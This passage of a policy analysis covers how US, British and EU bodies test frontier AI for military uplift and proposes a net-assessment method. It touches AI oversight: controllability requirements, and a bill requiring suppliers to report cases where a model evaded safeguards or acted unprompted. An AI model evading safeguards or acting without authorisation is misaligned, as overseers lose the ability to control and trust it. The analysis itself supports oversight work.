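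CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, is typical of those it has published. CAISI compared the model's overall ability with that of American models and tested its safeguards. The safeguards allowed the model to help develop cyber attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. CAISI's joint study with the British AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only cyber capability.

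No government appears to have published an evaluation of what a frontier model adds to conventional military capability. The GAO is a government body, but its test of attack plans concerned terrorism. Anthropic's tests on finding people and writing drone software are the closest match, but Anthropic is a developer, and its tests did not measure uplift.

Outsiders cannot tell whether TRAINS has run military tests and kept the results secret, or whether nobody has run any. The government could resolve this without revealing any scores by stating which of the taskforce's areas it has tested and by what method. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, similarly argued that CAISI should publish what it is testing for, not only the names of its partners.

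### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a second route for testing models before release, and gave the leading role to the NSA. The process has four steps:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capability and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides, and a model that does becomes a "covered frontier model".
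3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this process to create a licensing system.

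The threshold measures only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that greatly improved military planning but was mediocre at hacking. This gap may be small for general-purpose models, which have tended to improve at many tasks together, but it would matter if a company trained a model specifically for planning or weapons engineering. The order also leaves unclear whether agencies may use their 30 days to test anything else. A month would be long enough to test a model on a secret set of military questions, but too short to organise a large trial with officers.

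The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

The Trump administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August, but an official gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not released it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director also did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

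There is a reasonable case for this secrecy. A commentary in Semafor argues that the real purpose is to give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. The same reasoning would apply to a test that revealed how to hide launchers from American sensors.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, replies that a government can publish a threshold and still keep its methods secret. Export-control rules did this for decades, for instance by stating what length of encryption key required a licence. De Mooy also questions how voluntary the process is. In the eight weeks after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks.

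The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, check the NSA's work, because they have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Their existing defence contracts would also make them plausible hosts for tests of conventional military capability, though centres that rely on Pentagon contracts are not fully independent of the Pentagon.

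### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence. It has four pillars. Adoption means getting the best models to national security staff "without delay". Adaptation means using commercial or open models wherever possible and customising them where necessary. Assurance means making sure the models work and stay under control. Accountability means using them lawfully and keeping commanders responsible.

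The assurance pillar requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A tool for planning fuel deliveries, for example, is reliable if it does its job under the stated conditions, and robust if it still performs when half the depots stop reporting. It is steerable if its makers can shape which objectives it pursues, and controllable if the staff can monitor and correct it. A tool could have all four properties without getting fuel delivered any sooner than the software it replaced. An armed force therefore has to measure uplift separately, which the memorandum covers only loosely, in a call for "rapid experimentation and validation".

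The assurance pillar also covers suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a model that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Benchmarks cannot test for this, but even an excellent model is unreliable for military use if its owner can switch it off during a campaign.

Several of the memorandum's deadlines bear on evaluation:

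| Due | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | Defence secretary |
| 3 September 2026 | Plan access to computing, including a test range for national security AI | White House science adviser and budget director |
| 3 October 2026 | Draft a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Defence secretary, director of national intelligence and NSA director |
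| 3 October 2026 | Submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | Defence secretary, through the NSA director, and director of national intelligence |

The standard test methods could matter most, because they would make results from different commands comparable. Agencies may keep them classified, and the test range depends on Congress funding it.

The memorandum also directs the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI and its uses. That information could support an assessment of a rival's forces, which neither of the two main questions covers, but the task does not include comparing two armed forces in a particular conflict.

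Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. In criticising the memorandum, War on the Rocks wrongly attributes to it a requirement to deploy new models within a month, which comes from a separate Pentagon strategy. Its other criticism, that the memorandum identifies no office responsible for assurance, is partly right. The memorandum assigns particular assurance tasks to senior officials, but it puts no single office in charge and directs no money to the work.

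In the US, responsibility for AI security is spread across many parts of government. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, even the White House budget office co-leads the policy on using AI in classified and military systems.

### A weaker testing centre and a new task force

In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The Pentagon's AI office, a founding member of TRAINS, became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a report on the Pentagon's announcement by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

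The centre's small budget was a more serious problem than its name. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If taking an officer away from normal duties for a week of testing cost $3,000 (an invented figure), a week-long planning trial with 300 officers would cost $900,000, or 9 percent of the centre's annual budget, before paying for graders or computing.

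CAISI also lost two directors in four months. The government hired one in April and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August, the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and members of Congress were asking why. Scale AI later published a benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with the centre.

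In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that politics could influence the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. In assessing conventional military capability, the White House would be well placed to bring the Pentagon and civilian testers together, but officials there would find it harder to report that a favoured military programme added nothing.

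The same month, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's responsibilities, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

At its first meeting, the task force agreed to ask the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The study will also cover other concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, which reports the White House's account of the meeting. The task force also plans a system through which AI companies would warn the government of hacks and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's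 safeguards.

The official list included conventional military capability in 2024, but the later ones did not. The table includes the White House Accord, which Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes as a voluntary agreement between Trump and technology executives.

| Date | Source of the list | Risk areas it names |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | TRAINS | Nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, cyber, critical infrastructure, conventional military |
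| June 2025 | CAISI's new tasks | Cyber, biological, chemical |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Cyber |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | Cyber, biological, chemical, unauthorised access to systems |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Cyber, biological, model control and accountability |

Some of these lists are open-ended, so someone may be working on a subject they omit. An omission may reflect what worried officials at the time. Cybersecurity Dive attributes the administration's renewed interest in testing to Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly without danger. No comparable event has drawn attention to military planning or drone engineering. Officials may also assume that the Pentagon is responsible for assessing conventional capability. But the Pentagon tests models mainly for its own use, so there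 may be nobody responsible for finding out how they would help an opponent.

### How the Pentagon tests what it uses

To assess an AI model in its possession, the Pentagon relies on test and evaluation, in which a defence ministry checks that a system works and is safe before and after fielding it. According to Apollo Research, the Pentagon's existing approach to AI rests on the principles that a model should dependably do its intended job and that people should be able to disengage it or switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, NIST and CAISI to refine the Pentagon's AI frameworks.

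These principles matter more as models become more capable. CNAS (2026) argues that AI systems used to be too weak to plan operations or analyse complex intelligence, but that trust will increasingly be the main limit on their use. A commander has to know that a model pursues the intended goal and that an enemy has not tampered with it.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts heavy pressure on this process by requiring the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive the department's own requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, but not those set by law. An article in War on the Rocks says the removal of many such rules is long overdue, but argues that the department has not put in place the staff and facilities it needs to evaluate the models it now adopts.

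One strong argument for speed is that if approval takes 18 months, as it sometimes has for military software, soldiers receive a model several versions old. But 30 days is too short for some of the most useful tests. Participants in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues had eight weeks, not counting the time needed to recruit them and analyse the results.

Having more suppliers also adds to testers' workload. On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors with access to its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If five of them each released four new models a year (invented figures), testers would have to start on another model about every 18 days.

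The Pentagon could get about 60 days to test a model by combining two periods. The June order lets agencies see a covered model up to 30 days before trusted partners do, and the strategy allows another 30 days after release. The developer would have to take part and agree to let the Pentagon use its early access for this testing. Commanders could also give the model to different headquarters in random order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison group for a few weeks.

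So far, the public has little evidence of what the strategy has achieved. The department set a deadline of July 2026 to first demonstrate its priority AI projects working in near-operational conditions. It missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status when War on the Rocks reported on them in August. The delay does not mean that the tools failed, but Congress still has very little evidence of whether the tools the Pentagon has on record as bought are helping.

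Congress has some influence because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a law. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. This framework addresses whether a model works. The act also creates a steering committee to study how more advanced AI, including AGI, could affect the armed forces. The committee could consider the military balance, though its forecast would need evidence from tests and exercises.

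In October 2026, the senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would add duties for large suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main provisions. Companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million would have to:

- describe their security practices, who can reach their models' files, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting;
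- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding the problem material.

This would help the Pentagon learn about problems that a short test could easily miss, such as a fault that appears once in a million uses. It would not reveal whether officers do better work with the model, because suppliers do not have that information and only the units that use the model could provide it.

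### Britain and the European Union

Britain also divides the work. Its AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry and concentrates on serious security risks such as cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. Conventional warfare is not one of its main areas, although the institute works with the defence ministry's laboratory. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, so it could more easily afford trials with human participants.

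The Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office commissioned the study of strategic competition from RAND in March 2024 to examine the wider military question. Over one month, the researchers selected about 200 sources from a list of 1,500, interviewed more than 50 officials and experts, and attended seven workshops or webinars. They recommended a plan to get more benefit from AI in defence, restrict its military use by hostile states and armed groups, and shape international rules.

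A study of this kind can identify effects that a benchmark would never include, such as a change in how two nuclear powers behave during a crisis. It is also cheap and quick. But it did not test a model, and interviews cannot establish how much a planning staff improves with a model's help. The experts consulted may also have read the same few papers, so agreement among 50 of them is weaker evidence than 50 independent judgments would be. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, so the study's framework is now more useful than its description of the technology.

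The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, mainly because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. An army's targeting software therefore falls outside the act, however powerful it is.

Despite the exclusion, the act still covers some frontier models that an army might use. Developers that sell general-purpose models to the public must meet its requirements, and they must evaluate the most capable models for systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for these models names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers may examine other risks as well, but European law does not specifically require them to assess what their models could add to conventional forces.

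Each European defence ministry has to decide for itself whether to test how frontier AI affects military capability. A small country could struggle to find enough planners for even one good trial, and its officers' scores might not apply to a larger force with different equipment. Several ministries could run the same test on their own staffs and pool the results. They would need to share the test questions and grading rules, but not their war plans.

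## Combining the evidence into one assessment

Net assessment is an established way to combine evidence such as a planning trial, the record of a bombing campaign and a rival's purchasing notices. An analyst cannot simply add these up, because each describes a different force doing a different job. Net assessment instead compares two opponents' forces in likely conflicts, allowing for doctrine, organisation and each side's response.

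### The Office of Net Assessment

Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from its creation in 1973 until January 2015. The office compared American forces, and the trends affecting them, with those of other countries, often looking 20 to 30 years ahead. A force's net strength is what remains after the enemy has acted against it. For example, a hypothetical air force with 500 bombers may have a net strength close to zero in the first week of a war if the enemy can keep its runways closed throughout that week.

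Marshall also commissioned outside research. The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025) lists some of the studies the institute did for him, including one on Soviet and Russian influence on Chinese military doctrine and one on measuring the value of situational awareness, or knowing where friendly and enemy forces are. Evaluators of AI face a similar measurement problem, because much of what a frontier model offers a headquarters is better situational awareness.

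CNAS (2025) credits the office with anticipating China's military challenge by several decades. Roll Call's *Pentagon Think Tank Moved in Org Chart Shuffle* (2013) reports that the office's former staff work in defence think tanks across Washington, so some of its admirers are not impartial. A few famous successes are also weak evidence of the accuracy of its other forecasts, many of which remain secret.

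On 13 March 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment to close. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that his memo also gave his deputy 30 days to plan a rebuilt office that fitted Hegseth's priorities. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, argued that the closure would turn the Pentagon towards short-term problems and weaken its analysis of Chinese strategy. The saving was small by Pentagon standards, as CNAS puts the staff at about a dozen and the research budget at roughly $20 million. Hegseth restored the office in October 2025, with lower status and less money. Other organisations can use its method if they have planners, intelligence analysts and access to test results.

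### Seven steps

The following procedure, which is a proposal, adapts net assessment to frontier AI:

1. Choose a conflict, a year and two opponents.
2. Estimate each side's uplift on the tasks that matter in that conflict.
3. Find the bottleneck that limits what each force can do.
4. Allow for the time each side needs to adopt the model.
5. Work out how the opponent would respond, and repeat the estimate.
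6. State the change in the military balance, with a confidence level.
7. Name the observations that would change the finding.

Suppose that in 2029 a country called Red tries to land troops on an island, and Blue tries to stop it by striking ports, ships and mobile missile launchers. The choice of conflict affects the rest of the assessment. A model that helps Blue repair its aircraft would matter in a six-month war but hardly at all if the landing is decided in five days. ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, an interview with a former US Air Force secretary in the first week of the Iran war, likewise presents that war as the wrong source of lessons for a fight with China.

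For the second step, Blue can run trials on its own staffs, but it has to estimate Red's uplift indirectly, by testing the models Red could obtain and judging how well Red's officers would use them. It would be easier to count Red's computers, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring national power in AI by a country's total computing capacity and number of frontier models. These figures could help show who can build or run advanced models, but they don't measure how well a country's analysts can find launchers.

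### What a faster step is worth

The third step needs some arithmetic, and all the figures here are illustrative. Suppose analysis takes 30 percent of Blue's targeting cycle, which is the time from spotting a target to striking it, and AI makes analysis ten times faster. The other 70 percent takes as long as before, and analysis shrinks to 3 percent of the original time:

*Speed-up of the whole cycle = 1 / (0.70 + 0.03) ≈ 1.37*

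A ten-hour cycle would therefore take 7.3 hours. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up of the whole cycle for other values of *p* and *s*.

| Share of the cycle spent on analysis | Analysis 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
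|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10.00 |

If analysis takes 30 percent of the cycle, even instant analysis cannot make the whole cycle one and a half times as fast. An evaluator should therefore time each stage of Blue's work before putting much effort into measuring the model's exact speed.

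A faster cycle increases the number of strikes only if Blue has enough munitions. Suppose Blue's staff prepares 50 targets per cycle, so the model raises the staff's output from 120 targets a day to about 164. If Blue has munitions for 100 strikes a day, the number of strikes does not rise. If it has enough for 140, strikes rise by 17 percent instead of 37.

If Blue instead had a fixed stock of 3,000 missiles, it would make the same number of strikes but run out after about 18 days rather than 25. Firing faster could help if the first week decides the landing, but would be a serious mistake in a longer war. Blue might gain more by using the model to choose targets. If the share of strikes that hit something of military value rose from 60 to 75 percent, the same missiles would produce a quarter more useful hits.

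Real stocks include many kinds of weapon. Kendall said in the ChinaTalk interview that long-range missiles were too expensive to use on a single truck or shelter, and that US forces would shift to cheap, plentiful guided bombs. Aircraft have to fly much closer to the target to drop these bombs, so the munitions limit depends partly on the enemy's air defences. RealClearDefense's *PME Controversy?*, a digest of defence headlines, includes a report that the United States had used up much of its stock of critical long-range missiles. If so, an assessment based on the stocks of February 2026 would overstate how many of these missiles are available.

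The formula also assumes that one team finishes each batch of targets before starting the next. Many headquarters work more like an assembly line, with each section handling a different batch. If analysis takes three hours and approval takes four, a finished batch appears every four hours, even if the model speeds up analysis. Faster analysis still shortens the time each batch takes from start to finish, which matters when the targets move.

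### Adoption and the enemy's response

According to Kendall, much new defence technology has had disappointing results because the US military fields nothing until one of its services wants to buy it. The fourth step therefore needs a date by which each side's ordinary units will use the model, which depends on that side's adoption capacity. If 40 percent of Blue's headquarters use it well by 2029, and the headquarters share the work equally, the force as a whole prepares about 15 percent more targets instead of 37 percent more. If Red catches up in 2031, the assessment may show an advantage for Blue in 2029 but not in 2032.

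The enemy's response can remove a gain much faster. Suppose Red's launchers stay in one place for eight hours. With a ten-hour cycle, Blue always strikes after they have left. With a 7.3-hour cycle, Blue can hit a launcher spotted within 42 minutes of its arrival, which would be about 9 percent of launchers if sightings were spread evenly over their stay. If Red then moves its launchers every seven hours, the gain disappears. Blue still gets some benefit, because launchers that move more often use more fuel, spend more time exposed on roads and have less time to fire.

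Iran responded in a similar way. Kendall says that by the sixth day of the war, US forces had struck the fixed targets they already knew about, while Iran had spread out its remaining forces, protecting some and hiding others. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought American planners had neglected Iran's likely response. In Semafor's *‘We’re not keeping up’*, he points to reports that Iran had damaged two radars worth half a billion dollars each, which he said had no air defences around them. Work inferred this neglect from the damage rather than from the planners' documents, but a team playing Iran in a wargame might well have attacked those radars.

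Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region during the war despite the American strikes, according to Scharre (2026) in *خسارة حرب المستقبل*, an Arabic translation of his article on American military superiority. He also reports that Iran destroyed an E-3 early-warning aircraft, leaving the United States with 15. An assessment that measured only the American strike rate would have missed most of this.

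An opponent can also attack the AI itself. Clancy and Naugle describe a contest in which each country tries to build up its own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workforce while degrading the other's, and they cite Iran's use of drones to target data centres. The fifth step should therefore include a case in which Blue's model goes offline after Blue has dismissed half its analysts.

### Stating the result without false precision

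A chain of estimates can produce an answer that looks far more exact than it is. Suppose Blue's analysts want to know how likely it is that faster targeting would change the outcome of the landing. They decide that four things would have to be true, and estimate the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
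| The uplift survives field conditions | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Analysis is the bottleneck | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Enough headquarters adopt the model in time | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Red fails to cancel the gain | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **All four** | **1%** | **8%** | **35%** |

None of the low or high estimates is extreme, but the combined low and high results differ by a factor of about 30, so reporting "8 percent" alone would be badly misleading. Working through the chain is still useful because it shows which estimate is worth improving. The chance that analysis is the bottleneck has the largest relative uncertainty of the four, and Blue could narrow it by timing its analysis and counting its missiles.

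Faster targeting is only one route by which AI could affect the landing. If deception and the control of uncrewed systems each also had an 8 percent chance of changing the outcome, and the three were independent, the chance that at least one would change it would be about 22 percent. Sceptics and believers can disagree strongly about the same evidence partly because sceptics focus on how many things have to go right for one route to work, while believers focus on how many routes there are.

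The finding might then read: "In a 2029 landing, frontier AI would probably raise the number of targets Blue hits in the first week by 5 to 15 percent. The chance that faster targeting would change the outcome is about 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 35 percent. Our confidence is low because nobody has timed Blue's approval process under attack." The confidence level describes how good the evidence for the probability is. Readers need both because a low-confidence estimate may change completely after one good exercise.

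The seventh step makes the finding easier to correct. Blue's analysts could write down that they would raise the estimate if missile production doubled or if a model began to handle approvals reliably. They would lower it if a trial showed that jamming removed most of the time saved, or if Red's launcher crews began to practise moving every four hours. Someone should be assigned to look for each sign.

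### Planning for the worst

A government may have to act before the estimate improves. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that leaders should prepare now for severe disruption, although nobody can know how AI will develop. They point out that the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's plans. Policymakers could foresee many of the underlying forces, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest problems those forces might cause. Chorev and Predd want officials to think through possible trade-offs in advance and identify practical steps to take today.

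All their examples are crises that happened, so they cannot show how often governments prepare for crises that never come. In the late 1950s, for example, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining a large lead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few and that the United States was ahead.

The right choice depends on what preparation costs and how much harm it prevents. In an invented example, a threat would cost an unprepared country $50 billion. Limited preparation costs $1 billion and cuts the damage to $20 billion. A full programme costs $10 billion and cuts the damage to $5 billion.

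| Choice | Total cost if the threat appears | Total cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $50 billion | $0 |
| Limited preparation | $21 billion | $1 billion |
| Full programme | $15 billion | $10 billion |

A government that considers only the worst outcome would choose the full programme, because it costs the least if the threat appears, at $15 billion. A government that wants the lowest average cost would choose limited preparation if the chance of the threat is between about 3 and 60 percent. Limited preparation also has the lowest maximum regret, which is the most a choice could cost beyond the best choice in hindsight. The maximum is $6 billion for limited preparation, $10 billion for the full programme and $35 billion for doing nothing.

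On these figures, even a forecast as vague as "between 1 and 35 percent" would justify limited preparation over most of its range. Chorev and Predd's argument is convincing for steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as writing plans and running exercises. It is much weaker for expensive programmes, especially if a rival responds by speeding up its own, making the threat more likely.

Fear of a rival can also lead a government to adopt tools it has barely tested. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race with China is used to justify lower safety and security standards, and that unreliable models could then put American forces at a disadvantage. A worst-case plan should therefore allow for Blue's AI failing as well as Red's working.

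### Secrecy

The best data on both forces are classified, so few people can check an official assessment, and a mistake could easily go unnoticed. Many of Marshall's studies were highly classified and some had only one or two readers, according to the political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in The New York Times (2025).

The Pentagon has also removed 25 years of annual weapons test reports from public view, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, which relays a report by the American outlet Responsible Statecraft. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details and identify American weaknesses. This is plausible, since models are good at connecting scattered pieces of information, but critics fear that removing the reports will hide flaws in weapons.

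IFP, a Washington think tank, says that AI developers also conceal much of what they know about frontier models because of competition, and that the few briefings policymakers get tend to be general and sanitised.

A government can reduce the problem without publishing its war plans. It could give the same classified data to a second security-cleared team without revealing the first team's answer. If the two teams reached very different results, ministers would learn that the evidence was weaker than either report suggested. The government could also publish the procedure and the type of conflict it examined, so that outsiders could at least criticise the reasoning.

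### Pressure from officials and suppliers

Governments can cut the staff of independent assessors. In May 2025, Hegseth cut staff at the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, which Congress had created in 1983 to oversee weapons tests. He said that the cut would save $300 million a year and that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). GAO (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office's civilian jobs fell from 126 to 30, and it now oversees only 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track buying route, according to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling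 authority from the military services* (2026).

The White House budget director, Russ Vought, said in 2025 that GAO "shouldn't exist", and in March 2026 he told agencies that its views were not binding (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*).

Some Pentagon offices must both promote a technology and judge it. In August 2025, the department moved its AI office under its research chief to help drive adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Military Times reports that the new drone office can decide whether its programmes advance and stop any system from reaching the field. Giving one office both roles could speed up good programmes, but it also gives officials a reason to overlook weak results.

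Suppliers can influence which questions an assessment covers. Vesti.bg's *Мъск поема ключова роля в Пентагона след рязък завой на Хегсет*, a Bulgarian account of Politico's reporting, says Hegseth created Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the future of war, under Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Musk's and Luckey's companies both sell to the Pentagon. The leaders of such a study could easily conclude that armed forces need more of what their companies make, even if everyone involved is sincere.

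Excluding suppliers would deprive the assessors of the people who know the models best. It would be better for suppliers to provide data and comment on drafts, while people with no stake in the result choose the conflicts and grade the tests. Congress could also commission a second assessment from a body outside the Pentagon. Assessors are freer to criticise a policy if they do not work for the official who made it. In 2013, however, Roll Call reported a plan under which Marshall's office would answer to the Pentagon's policy chief instead of directly to the defence secretary. These safeguards cannot stop a defence secretary from closing an office, but they can make interference more visible.

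### Findings that expire

A new frontier model may come out before analysts have finished assessing the last one. This matters less when something other than the model limits the force. If a new model made Blue's analysis 20 times faster instead of ten, the whole cycle would speed up by a factor of 1.40 instead of 1.37. The factor would rise much more, to 2.17, if the new model instead took over another stage that made up 30 percent of the work and did it ten times faster.

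Analysts can therefore rerun the uplift tests when an important model appears, and keep their estimates of geography, missile stocks and training time until those change. IFP expects evaluation suites to last many years without major updates, which looks optimistic given how quickly models have reached top scores on many benchmarks. A timed exercise with a real staff should last longer than a set of questions, because it still measures something useful once every model scores full marks on the questions.

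IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year for all the work the government had given it, including $13.7 million to monitor AI and run evaluations. It puts the centre's actual funding at about $15 million, which includes part of a temporary loan. These figures don't cover comparing two armed forces.

### Borrowed safety terms

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that AI developers have loosened the meaning of terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", so that a model can appear to meet military standards when it does not. In engineering, these terms belong to a strict process for showing that a system stays below a tolerable level of risk. For example, Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. If a developer reports that a model has "passed red-teaming" without giving any such limit, a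 commander learns very little about how often it will fail.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard for acceptable risk, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Horowitz takes nearly the opposite view, that a missile-warning system should be compared with whatever did the job before. A hypothetical example shows why comparing averages is not enough. Suppose the staffs of 100 headquarters each have a 5 percent chance of missing a warning, independently of one another, so on average five miss it. If all 100 headquarters instead rely on one model that has a 4 percent chance of missing it, the average miss rate falls. But there is now a 4 percent chance that every headquarters misses the warning, which would almost never happen with independent staffs.

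An assessment can answer this objection by treating uplift and safety as separate questions. Comparing a model with people is the right way to estimate uplift, but a government deciding whether to field the model needs a maximum failure rate that applies even if people do the same job badly. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which are acceptable. Blue's analysts could likewise report the model's failure rate and let elected officials set the limit. The analysts should not assume that Red will choose the same limit, because a government that tolerates more accidents can field a model sooner.

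## What an assessment can decide in policy

Suppose Blue's analysts report, with low confidence, that frontier AI would raise the number of targets Blue hits in the first week by 5 to 15 percent. That estimate could justify lending a model to ten headquarters for a year, but not scrapping a fleet of crewed fighters. How much evidence a government needs depends on how serious a mistake would be and how easily the government could undo it. The table lists a proposed standard for each of five decisions.

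| Decision | Finding that would justify acting | Cost of acting if the finding is wrong | Cost of waiting if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and field a model | Ordinary staffs do better with it in field conditions, and it fails less often than a set limit | Units depend on a tool that misleads them or disappears | Staffs work more slowly than they could |
| Reshape forces | Uncrewed systems or decoys work in large numbers against an enemy who adapts | The force lacks what it gave up, perhaps for decades | Factories and training start too late |
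| Restrict models or chips | The newest models give far more uplift than those a rival already has | Developers lose sales, and the rival builds its own supply | The rival gains the capability sooner |
| Protect model weights | A thief would gain something it could not soon get another way | Research slows, and fewer units can use the model | The thief keeps the model for good |
| Seek an agreement | Both sides would be safer, and each could check the other | One side keeps a limit that the other breaks | Dangerous practices become routine |

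### Buying and fielding

A trial with a ministry's own staffs is most directly useful for deciding what to buy. The ministry can act through its contracts and its power to approve software for military networks, and it can limit the harm from a mistake by starting with a few headquarters.

The trial should test the model together with the tools and data people will use with it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who claims to get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official complained that they could not use the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform inside an email inbox or build agents with it, although many other users have deployed agents there. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that connecting an existing model to more data could help more than buying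 a better one.

User numbers are a poor substitute for a trial. The Pentagon said that over 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months, deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, and cut many tasks from months to days. It gave no comparison with people doing the same work without the platform.

#### The dispute with Anthropic

A buyer also has to agree with the supplier on what the model may do. The Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree. The undisputed facts of the case are in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

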